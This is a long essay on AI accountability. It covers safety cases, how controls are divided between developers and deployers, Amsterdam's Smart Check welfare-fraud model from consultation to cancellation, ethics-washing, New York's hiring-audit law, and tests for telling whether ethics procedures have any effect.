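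Defenders reply that a case exposes its premises, so critics know what to attack. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies a related method to an AI-enabled simulation of UK airspace, has teams state their assumptions openly so that people inside and outside the project can judge the argument or suggest how to fill its gaps. The reply is convincing only if critics can see the case and somebody has to answer them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that a team should record why it dismissed each defeater, so reviewers can check its reasoning.

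A number can make a weak case look rigorous. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a case about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident that all seven held, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the invented office were 90% sure of each of its three supporting claims, and the claims were independent, it could be only 73% sure that all three were true.

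New evidence can also overturn a claim after a team has written the case. Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025), in *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, propose updating the case with test results throughout a system's life. To demonstrate this, they tested a language model that rates financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Its reported accuracy was 0.88 on its original data, but they measured only 0.57 on Indian news. Standard fairness measures showed no significant difference between groups, so a team that looked only at those could have missed the problem. The datasets may differ in more than country, but the result was still good reason to doubt the claim that the model worked well across regions.

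### General-purpose models

The invented tax office's audit model has one purpose, so a single organisation can manage most of the controls. A general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, and its developer can't foresee them all. Suppose the office uses a language model to summarise filers' appeal letters. The developer may have tested the model on summaries in general, but it would not know that the model often left out foster carers' explanations of their allowances. Only the office, as the deployer, has the letters and can find the carers.

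A sensible division gives each control to whoever has the evidence and the power to act on it:

| Control | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to proceed | Decides whether to release the model and which uses to prohibit | Decides whether its own use is acceptable |
| Release tests | Tests for dangers common to many uses and publishes known weaknesses | Tests the model on its own cases and the groups it affects |
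| Built-in limits | Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests | Restricts the data the model can read and the actions it can take |
| Review and appeal | Provides the records that reviewers need | Employs the reviewers and hears appeals |
| Monitoring | Looks for misuse and faults across customers | Measures the effects on the people in its care |
| Withdrawal | Gives notice before changing or retiring a model | Keeps another way of doing the work |

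Hopkins and colleagues describe real supply chains in which one company supplies the data, another the model and a third the product, so responsibility is spread among them. A few large companies dominate the most advanced models, and a customer that has built its product around one model may find it costly to switch. The office could ask its supplier to fix the summaries but probably couldn't force it to. It can still stop using the model, which is why NIST's framework calls for contingency plans for failures in high-risk systems from other companies.

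If the developer releases a new version of the model, the office should repeat its tests by running that version on a stored set of appeal letters before switching, even if the developer reports that it is better overall. The contract should require the developer to tell the office about such changes, because the office might not otherwise detect them.

A change of use should also reopen the value questions. If the new version can recommend whether an appeal should succeed, staff may start using it for that. Filers agreed to have a machine summarise their letters, not judge them, so the office should ask them again. The value questions should also be reopened if the welfare agency borrows the audit model. Filers and officials agreed on the 1.25 limit for audits that take up a week of someone's time, but a mistaken suspicion at the welfare agency could leave a family unable to pay its rent.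 The agency would have to consult the people who receive benefits and set its own limit.

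## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, from consultation to cancellation

Amsterdam tried much of what the invented tax office does, but on a real system. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed Smart Check (in Dutch, Slimme Check), a model for choosing which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Officials consulted benefit recipients, picked a fairness measure, corrected the model after a bad test, tried it on live applications and then withdrew it. They also gave their code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which published its findings with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw in June 2025.

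### What the city wanted

The Dutch government had recently wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It had searched for fraud partly with an algorithm that built risk profiles. The whole government resigned in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces MIT Technology Review's article, describes city officials who had studied such scandals and thought they could do better.

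In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can delay payments that people badly need. The city wanted a model to take over the screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because recipients must repay any benefits they were not entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

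The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up any prejudice in caseworkers' earlier decisions. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out another weakness in the data: more than half of the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

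### The advice to stop

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In the autumn of 2021, about two years after design work began, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

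Open Research Amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, lists three objections. The council thought it was discriminatory to treat features such as age as signs of fraud. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, given how few applications were irregular. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

In its letter, the council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent, and the city ran every applicant's data through the model to look for them. Supporters could answer that caseworkers already read every application and that the model was also meant to find honest mistakes.

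The city removed age and some other variables, and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the whole council would never have supported Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. He may be right that no redesign would have satisfied them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. But the council had given reasons, and one of them has a close parallel in law. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026) explains that a seemingly neutral practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group is lawful in the Netherlands only if it serves a legitimate aim, is proportionate to that aim and could not be replaced by something less intrusive.

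The consultation had little chance of changing the decision to build. The council could only advise, and it heard about the plan after the city had worked on it for two years. Its advice affected which variables the model used, which puts its role at about the consultation level of Arnstein's ladder. Elected councillors had even less influence at this stage. They learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it, and one, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

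### The city's measure of fairness

City officials chose the fairness measure themselves. They compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They decided against comparing the share of flags that were wrong, because they thought it had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups.

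The choice made a large difference. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model, and the ratios follow from them.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
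| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch applicants. But among applicants who had done nothing to merit investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to face one. The figures differ because the city's measure divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people the model was right to flag. In these data, about 60% of non-Dutch applications merited investigation, against 47% of Dutch ones. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to exactly 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

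Those percentages depend on what officials judged worth investigating, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Even so, people who had filled in their forms correctly would probably have cared more about the third row of the table than the second.

Neither row covers most of the Participation Council's objections. A model could wrongly flag the same share of every group and still process thousands of people's records to find a few bad applications. The city measured bias but had no measure of whether the project was worth that intrusion. In her report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts concludes that fairness metrics can never replace the legal test for discrimination, because that test requires a judgement about the context.

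### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The team also tested the caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

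The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and meriting investigation. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups and, in internal tests, was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

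The correction increased other disparities. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children. Flags also became less equally accurate for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as expected from the mathematics of fairness measures.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model could pass a test on each characteristic and still treat combinations of them unfairly. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of Dutch women, 20% of Dutch men, 20% of migrant women and 10% of migrant men, and the four groups are the same size. The rate is 15% for women, men, Dutch people and migrants, but migrant women are twice as likely as Dutch women to face a needless investigation. Testing every combination would help, but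 the groups soon become too small to measure.

### The live pilot

The city tried the corrected model on live applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while Open Research Amsterdam says it started in April. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation, and its bias changed direction.

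| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More wrong flags for Dutch applicants | More for women |
| Original model | 30% more for non-Dutch applicants | 14% more for men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Still more for men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | More for Dutch applicants | 22% more for women |

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the model flagged too many people because its threshold for flagging an application, a score of 0.56, was too low. Half the applications in the training data merited investigation. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application in that data merited investigation, or odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of live applications did, the odds at that score would be 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.096 to 1, which is a 9% chance. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias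 is harder to explain.

The gap in wrong flags between women and men may partly have been chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the difference would be only 18 people, and the margin of error on the 2.2-point gap would be about 3.1 points. If wrong flags were twice as common in both groups, the same relative difference would narrowly pass the usual test for statistical significance. That uncertainty would fit the city's account that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

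The city's account is otherwise more favourable than the journalists'. Open Research Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists' version seems more reliable, because Lighthouse Reports published its method and detailed results, and de Koning's team was itself reluctant to continue testing. But privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The staff could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results.

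### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot". He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The council agreed in April 2024 not to extend the pilot or develop the model further.

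The controls worked in the sense that live testing revealed a problem and someone with enough authority, who was not running the project, acted on it. De Koning and others on the team did not think the results were necessarily a reason to scrap the model, and wanted about 12 more months to refine it. The city did not depend on the model, because caseworkers could take over again. The pilot affected real people, but relatively few.

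Other parts of the design were weaker. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which left the city without a direct comparison, although Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications. The condition for continuing was also poor. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the alderman stopped because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No pilot of 1,600 applications could have ruled it out, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test. With a limit such as the invented tax office's ratio of 1.25, and a sample large enough to check it, the team would have known in advance what it had to achieve.

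### Success or failure

On a favourable reading, the process worked. The city tested an idea, found that it missed its goals and withdrew it before it could harm many people. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which was a reasonable gamble if the projected savings of €2.4 million a year were realistic. Officials also let outsiders examine a failure they could have kept quiet.

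Critics think the project should never have got that far. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said her group had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the constant demand for paperwork. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

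The evidence supports the favourable view of the city's decision to stop the project, but it also supports the critics' view of the decision to start it. Open Research Amsterdam notes that city councillors shared many of the Participation Council's concerns, but the alderman stopped the project because of its test results, not because welfare recipients had objected. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have expanded the model, even though the objection that the project was disproportionate would have been just as strong.

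Some of those involved regret the cancellation because the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased, as Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out. Van der Vliet agreed that caseworkers discriminated and said her group had always said so. Her answer makes sense if the aim is to reduce suspicion of applicants in general, but it doesn't help a woman whom a caseworker wrongly flags in the meantime.

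One case cannot settle whether a fair model of this kind is possible, since Smart Check had at least one fault that a better threshold might have fixed. It also cannot show what would have happened if the council had been able to veto the project in 2019. Amsterdam is a poor guide to how other cities behave, because it was unusually open and published its bias tests. Lighthouse Reports had found that Rotterdam never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

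### What happened afterwards

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, on a proposal made a few weeks after the alderman's announcement. The municipality attributed the decision to an evaluation that had found the system was not working properly, and did not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Until it had a replacement for the Participation Council, the municipality planned to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients, though no ordinance required it to.

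The city now presents the project as an example of participation. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but omits its advice to stop, which appears only in the longer account. The public register entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry gives no pilot results.

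Other AI work in the city shows signs of a better approach. Open Research Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* tells project teams to make clear from the start what participants can influence and what will happen to their input. It also describes a residents' panel, set up in 2024, that works with engineers throughout the development of an image recognition system for public spaces.

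Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on Smart Check, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again. Caseworkers still screen the applications. The city promised a report on their biases but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

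## How to tell when values have become a formality

An organisation can publish its values, consult stakeholders and commission audits, and then build the same system it would have built anyway. Its records may look much like those of an organisation that changed its plans. For instance, Amsterdam's short summary of the consultation on Smart Check leaves out the advice to stop. Critics of AI ethics think such cases are common, and they have separate complaints about principles, participation and audits.

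### Principles, participation and audits as show

By 2019, at least 84 public-private initiatives had published principles for AI, which seemed to be converging on a set much like the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned that the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims and fiduciary duties (duties to put someone else's interests first), a professional history with its own norms, proven ways to translate principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. For example, a doctor can lose her licence for ignoring her patients' interests, but a data scientist at the invented tax office needs no licence, so he couldn't be disciplined in this way for ignoring equal treatment.

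Roberts and Zarrin interviewed 11 practitioners, and their findings fit the complaint about common aims. They sorted the practitioners' reasoning into three approaches, centred on the customer and the law, on technical safeguards, or on moral responsibility. Most practitioners kept largely to one approach across dilemmas. Part of Mittelstadt's criticism is now out of date, since engineers have IEEE 7000 and the EU has passed its AI Act. But nobody has proved that IEEE 7000 works, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

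Companies can also use ethics to avoid regulation. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) describes how people came to associate the word "ethics" with self-regulation and a shallow appearance of good behaviour. A company that writes its own principles can choose the ones that restrict it least, then argue that it doesn't need a law. Bietti also criticises the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse it.

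Participation can benefit the organisation more than the participants. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing" and distinguishes between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. Participation is work when a company trains a model on people's data without consent or payment, and consultation when it runs a one-off focus group. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether to build a model at all. If the invented office asked 40 filers to attend its two-day panel without pay and then changed nothing, it would have taken 640 hours of their time and could still call its model "co-designed".

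In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued more broadly that organisations expecting an audit tend to rearrange their work so that an auditor can check it, which may do little for the work's purpose. In the tax office, a complete set of signed forms would impress an auditor more than an unrecorded phone call in which a foster carer explained what was wrong with the model.

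### Bad faith and good intentions

Some of these criticisms concern bad faith, where an organisation wants to appear ethical without making the sacrifices that ethics requires. But sincere people can also follow a procedure that has no effect. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. In 2018 she told him that she and her colleagues had discovered that a client was involved in harming migrant families at borders. The client wanted help improving its installation of the company's software. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter explaining their objections, and their manager seemed supportive. A senior executive replied, in effect, that they should do their jobs, and the company hired a contractor to help the client instead.

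Francine noticed a problem and raised it, as most ethics toolkits recommend. Raising it spared her from doing the work but made no difference to the families. This outcome did not require anyone in the story to be cynical about ethics. The executive worried that if one employee could refuse a client, anyone could.

Bad faith and sincere but ineffective efforts need different remedies. More training or better workshops won't help if managers are acting in bad faith, because they already know what they are avoiding. In that case, outsiders need access to the evidence and some way to impose a penalty. Sincere staff may need earlier involvement, more time or the power to delay a decision. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, so it is usually more practical to ask what a procedure changed.

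### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of whether compulsory audits do better than voluntary principles. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, as in the 80% rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although other discrimination laws would apply.

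For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audit reports and notices in autumn 2023. The students searched as a determined job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

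These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether one was required, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Some employers may also have sent their notices by email, where the students could not see them.

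Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the 80% rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published results are probably better than those of a typical tool.

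A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), collected all 116 audits that could be found up to early November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios on average, and one low ratio is enough for an audit to be counted here. Some audits could not have revealed bias. At least one used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies, so an employer's audit may contain little or nothing about its own hiring.

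Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Under this kind of worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools were biased, but one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked data on the vast majority of applicants.

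Good enforcement might have caught some of this. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

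The law had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, and researchers could criticise the audits only because employers had published them. But nobody can tell whether discrimination fell. Much of the law's weakness was avoidable. Lawmakers let employers decide whether the law applied, set no minimum ratio and created no central register of audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. These gaps would have made it fairly easy for an employer to treat the audit as a formality.

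### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether principles influence individuals even without enforcement. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body whose code is meant to guide ethical decisions in software development. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. A random half learned that the company's culture was built on ACM's code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

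Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas about topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Many were based on questions that programmers had posted online. The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the dilemmas, even when the two students who had barely looked at the code were excluded.

The experiment is good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. If half of the professionals without the code chose an option, the share choosing it among those with the code would have had to differ by roughly 19 percentage points to pass the usual significance test, even before correcting for testing 11 dilemmas. Some dilemmas also left little room for improvement. When the choice was between copying company data to a personal drive and staying late at work, 32 of 34 students without the code chose to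 stay late, as did 27 of 29 with it. The company had strong ethical standards in both versions, so the experiment tested what a code adds to a general reminder about ethics. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, but several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

Knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter more. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen case, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned that scandal said they would write such software, and the others were significantly more willing to. McNamara and colleagues didn't assign anyone to learn about the scandal, so students who follow the news may differ from the others in other ways. Still, the invented office could reasonably begin its training with the Dutch benefits scandal instead of a list of principles.

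### What the largest companies disclose

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines what big companies tell the public about AI risks. It covers the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model found and classified relevant passages in 539 documents, mostly gathered in early 2026, and people checked the classifications against a list of 24 risks. Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. For the largest 1,000, the estimate was 62%, with a margin of error of eight percentage points.

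Companies did not concentrate on the risks that experts considered most serious. None of the largest 100 acknowledged that AI could concentrate power or that competition could lead developers to neglect safety. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment.

Of the largest 100 companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risk, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. Only 68 had acknowledged any risk, so at least three described measures without saying what risk they addressed. A reader can't judge whether an "AI ethics board" is adequate without knowing which problems it is supposed to prevent.

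Saeri and colleagues measured what companies disclose, not what they do. A company might manage its risks well without disclosing it, or acknowledge a risk and do nothing. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers chose the companies. The study therefore can't show how much of corporate ethics is a formality, but it does show that the public usually can't find out.

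### What formal duties give to staff

The best argument for formal duties is that they help people inside an organisation who already want to act. Wong suggests that standards, laws and company policies can provide "handholds" for people like Francine, who had only a letter and her conscience. He cites research on companies that had introduced privacy impact assessments, which data protection law often requires. Employees who cared about fairness used these assessments to raise it, although the procedure was designed for something else. Another study found that the EU's data protection law gave developers, mostly in North America, a chance to shape how their employers interpreted the law's spirit.

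In the invented tax office, an analyst worried about foster carers would have no authority to delay the model. But if the office had to complete a data protection assessment before using the model, she could put her concern on the form, and somebody would have to answer it before signing. She could also ask for money to interview ten carers, since the office would need evidence for its answer. Without this requirement, she would have to rely on her manager's goodwill.

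Published principles can serve a similar purpose. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that they are often vague, but proposes that internal auditors check a system against them before release. Even a promise made mostly for public relations could then become awkward to break. Compulsory disclosure can change behaviour too. Saeri and colleagues cite a study that found British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they had to report them. But emissions are counted in a common unit by an established method, whereas two companies that report on "fairness" may be measuring different things.

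This reply is partly convincing. The privacy assessments gave employees a chance to argue for fairness, but that doesn't show that they won the argument or that any product became fairer. Raising such issues also takes extra work and can harm a person's career, and Wong notes that the work often falls on people from groups that are under-represented in the industry. New York's law imposed a duty on employers but gave rejected candidates no right to sue under it. A formal duty is most likely to help if it entitles a particular person to information, an answer or a delay. It may be worth keeping even if nobody has used it yet, but until someone does, the organisation shouldn't cite it as evidence that its systems respect people's values.

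### Whether risk management suits rights

A deeper objection is that risk management is the wrong way to protect rights, even when people do it sincerely. A risk manager accepts any risk within the organisation's tolerance, but a right is supposed to guarantee something. If the invented office audited a woman because she was born abroad, it could not justify the audit by saying that such audits were rare and within its tolerance.

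The 80% rule shows how a tolerance can replace a right. American law prohibits discrimination in hiring, but according to Wright and colleagues, employers and developers have strong incentives to aim for the rule's threshold to avoid scrutiny. If a tool rejects a woman because of her sex, she has the same complaint whether the tool's selection-rate ratio is 0.79 or 0.81.

The usual answer is to treat rights as fixed limits, like the invented office's ban on audits based on place of birth. This works well for an organisation's own rules, since the office can delete birthplace from the model's data and discipline any auditor who looks it up. But the office can't guarantee that auditors will never act on prejudice or that hackers will never read a filer's bank records. It can only make these events less likely, and deciding how much to spend on that involves the same trade-off that critics wanted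 to avoid.

Limits on averages can also miss wrongs done to individuals. Suppose the office keeps the ratio of needless audits between self-employed people and employees at 1.24, under its limit of 1.25, but one auditor chose three of the cases because he dislikes immigrants. The office has met its requirement but still wronged three people. Its risk register should therefore treat every proven case as a breach, with no acceptable number of cases. For each breach, the office should stop the audit, correct the record and compensate the person, even if it could not have prevented the breach. The probability of a breach can help the office decide where to look for problems, but it doesn't change what the office owes someone whose rights it has violated.

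An organisation can also abandon a limit it set for itself, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, but not a right that a court will enforce. The objection therefore seems correct where only the organisation's own managers oversee risk management. It is much weaker where the law sets the limits and the people affected can go to court, because risk management is then a way to comply with the law, not a substitute for it.

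### Tests a reviewer can apply

A reviewer might be an auditor, a regulator, a journalist or a member of the organisation's own board. With each of these five questions, the reviewer is looking for evidence that a procedure has had an effect, and each kind of evidence can be faked.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | How an organisation could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the process stop a project? | The name and written powers of whoever can stop it, and a case in which they did | Relabel a project that failed for commercial reasons as an ethical refusal |
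| Did any input change a decision? | Dated versions of the design from before and after the consultation | Add an unpopular feature to the draft so that it can be removed |
| Is each refusal explained? | The original comments, with a decision and a reason for each | Merge awkward objections into a vague theme, or reuse one stock reason |
| Does each value lead to a check with an owner? | The latest result, the data behind it and what the owner did about it | Choose a metric that is easy to pass, or an owner with no authority |
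| Do the people affected see the result? | What they received, and whether they understood it | Publish it where nobody looks, or replace bad results with newer ones |

A stopped project is better evidence if the organisation lost something by stopping it. The reviewer can ask how much revenue or time it lost, and whether the project's sponsors objected. Richter and colleagues argue that a warning has to reach someone who can intervene even when intervening conflicts with delivery targets. In the invented office, the reviewer would ask the head of internal audit what would happen if she suspended the model a month before the end of the tax year. A lack of refusals proves little in an office that has considered two models. But if a company has approved 200 projects in a row, and each had a 1 in 50 chance of deserving refusal, the chance that all 200 deserved approval is less than 2%.

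To see whether input changed anything, the reviewer should look at drafts earlier than the one participants saw. If the hypothetical tax office's model first got access to bank records a week before the filers' panel met, and lost it a week later, the concession looks staged. The type of change also matters, since a clearer audit letter doesn't change who receives one. The reviewer can also ask participants whether they wanted the change.

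To check refusals, the reviewer should choose which of the original comments to trace, because the organisation will offer its best examples. Suppose filers sent the invented office 200 comments and it properly answered 140. If the reviewer picked ten at random, the chance that all ten had a proper answer would be less than 3%. The reason for a refusal should also be specific enough for the filer to dispute. "We considered your views carefully" is too vague to dispute, while "we kept the yearly income total because the model missed 30 more serious errors without it" gives her a figure to question.

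A named owner should be able to explain the latest result and describe what she did about the last bad one. The reviewer should also see the underlying data, since a table of impact ratios doesn't show whether the scores came from real applicants or were randomly generated. Human checks need similar scrutiny because, as Richter and colleagues warn, a person's approval can become an "empty ritual" after a system has already framed the decision. If an auditor approved 500 flagged returns in an eight-hour day, she averaged less than a minute on each. Her rejection rate is also useful evidence, but a manager who expected the reviewer to ask for it could tell staff to reject a few returns at random. Checking the reasons for those rejections would help expose this.

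The simplest way to test whether people can see a result is to ask some of them to find it. The Cornell students looked through 17 to 19 web pages on average, often without success, and few job applicants would search that long. The invented office's reviewer could give ten filers half an hour to find the audit rates for employees and self-employed people, then ask them what the figures mean and how to complain. Reviewers should also keep dated copies of what they find. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that new audits often appeared at the same web address as the old ones, so anyone who hadn't saved last year's audit couldn't tell whether the results had improved.
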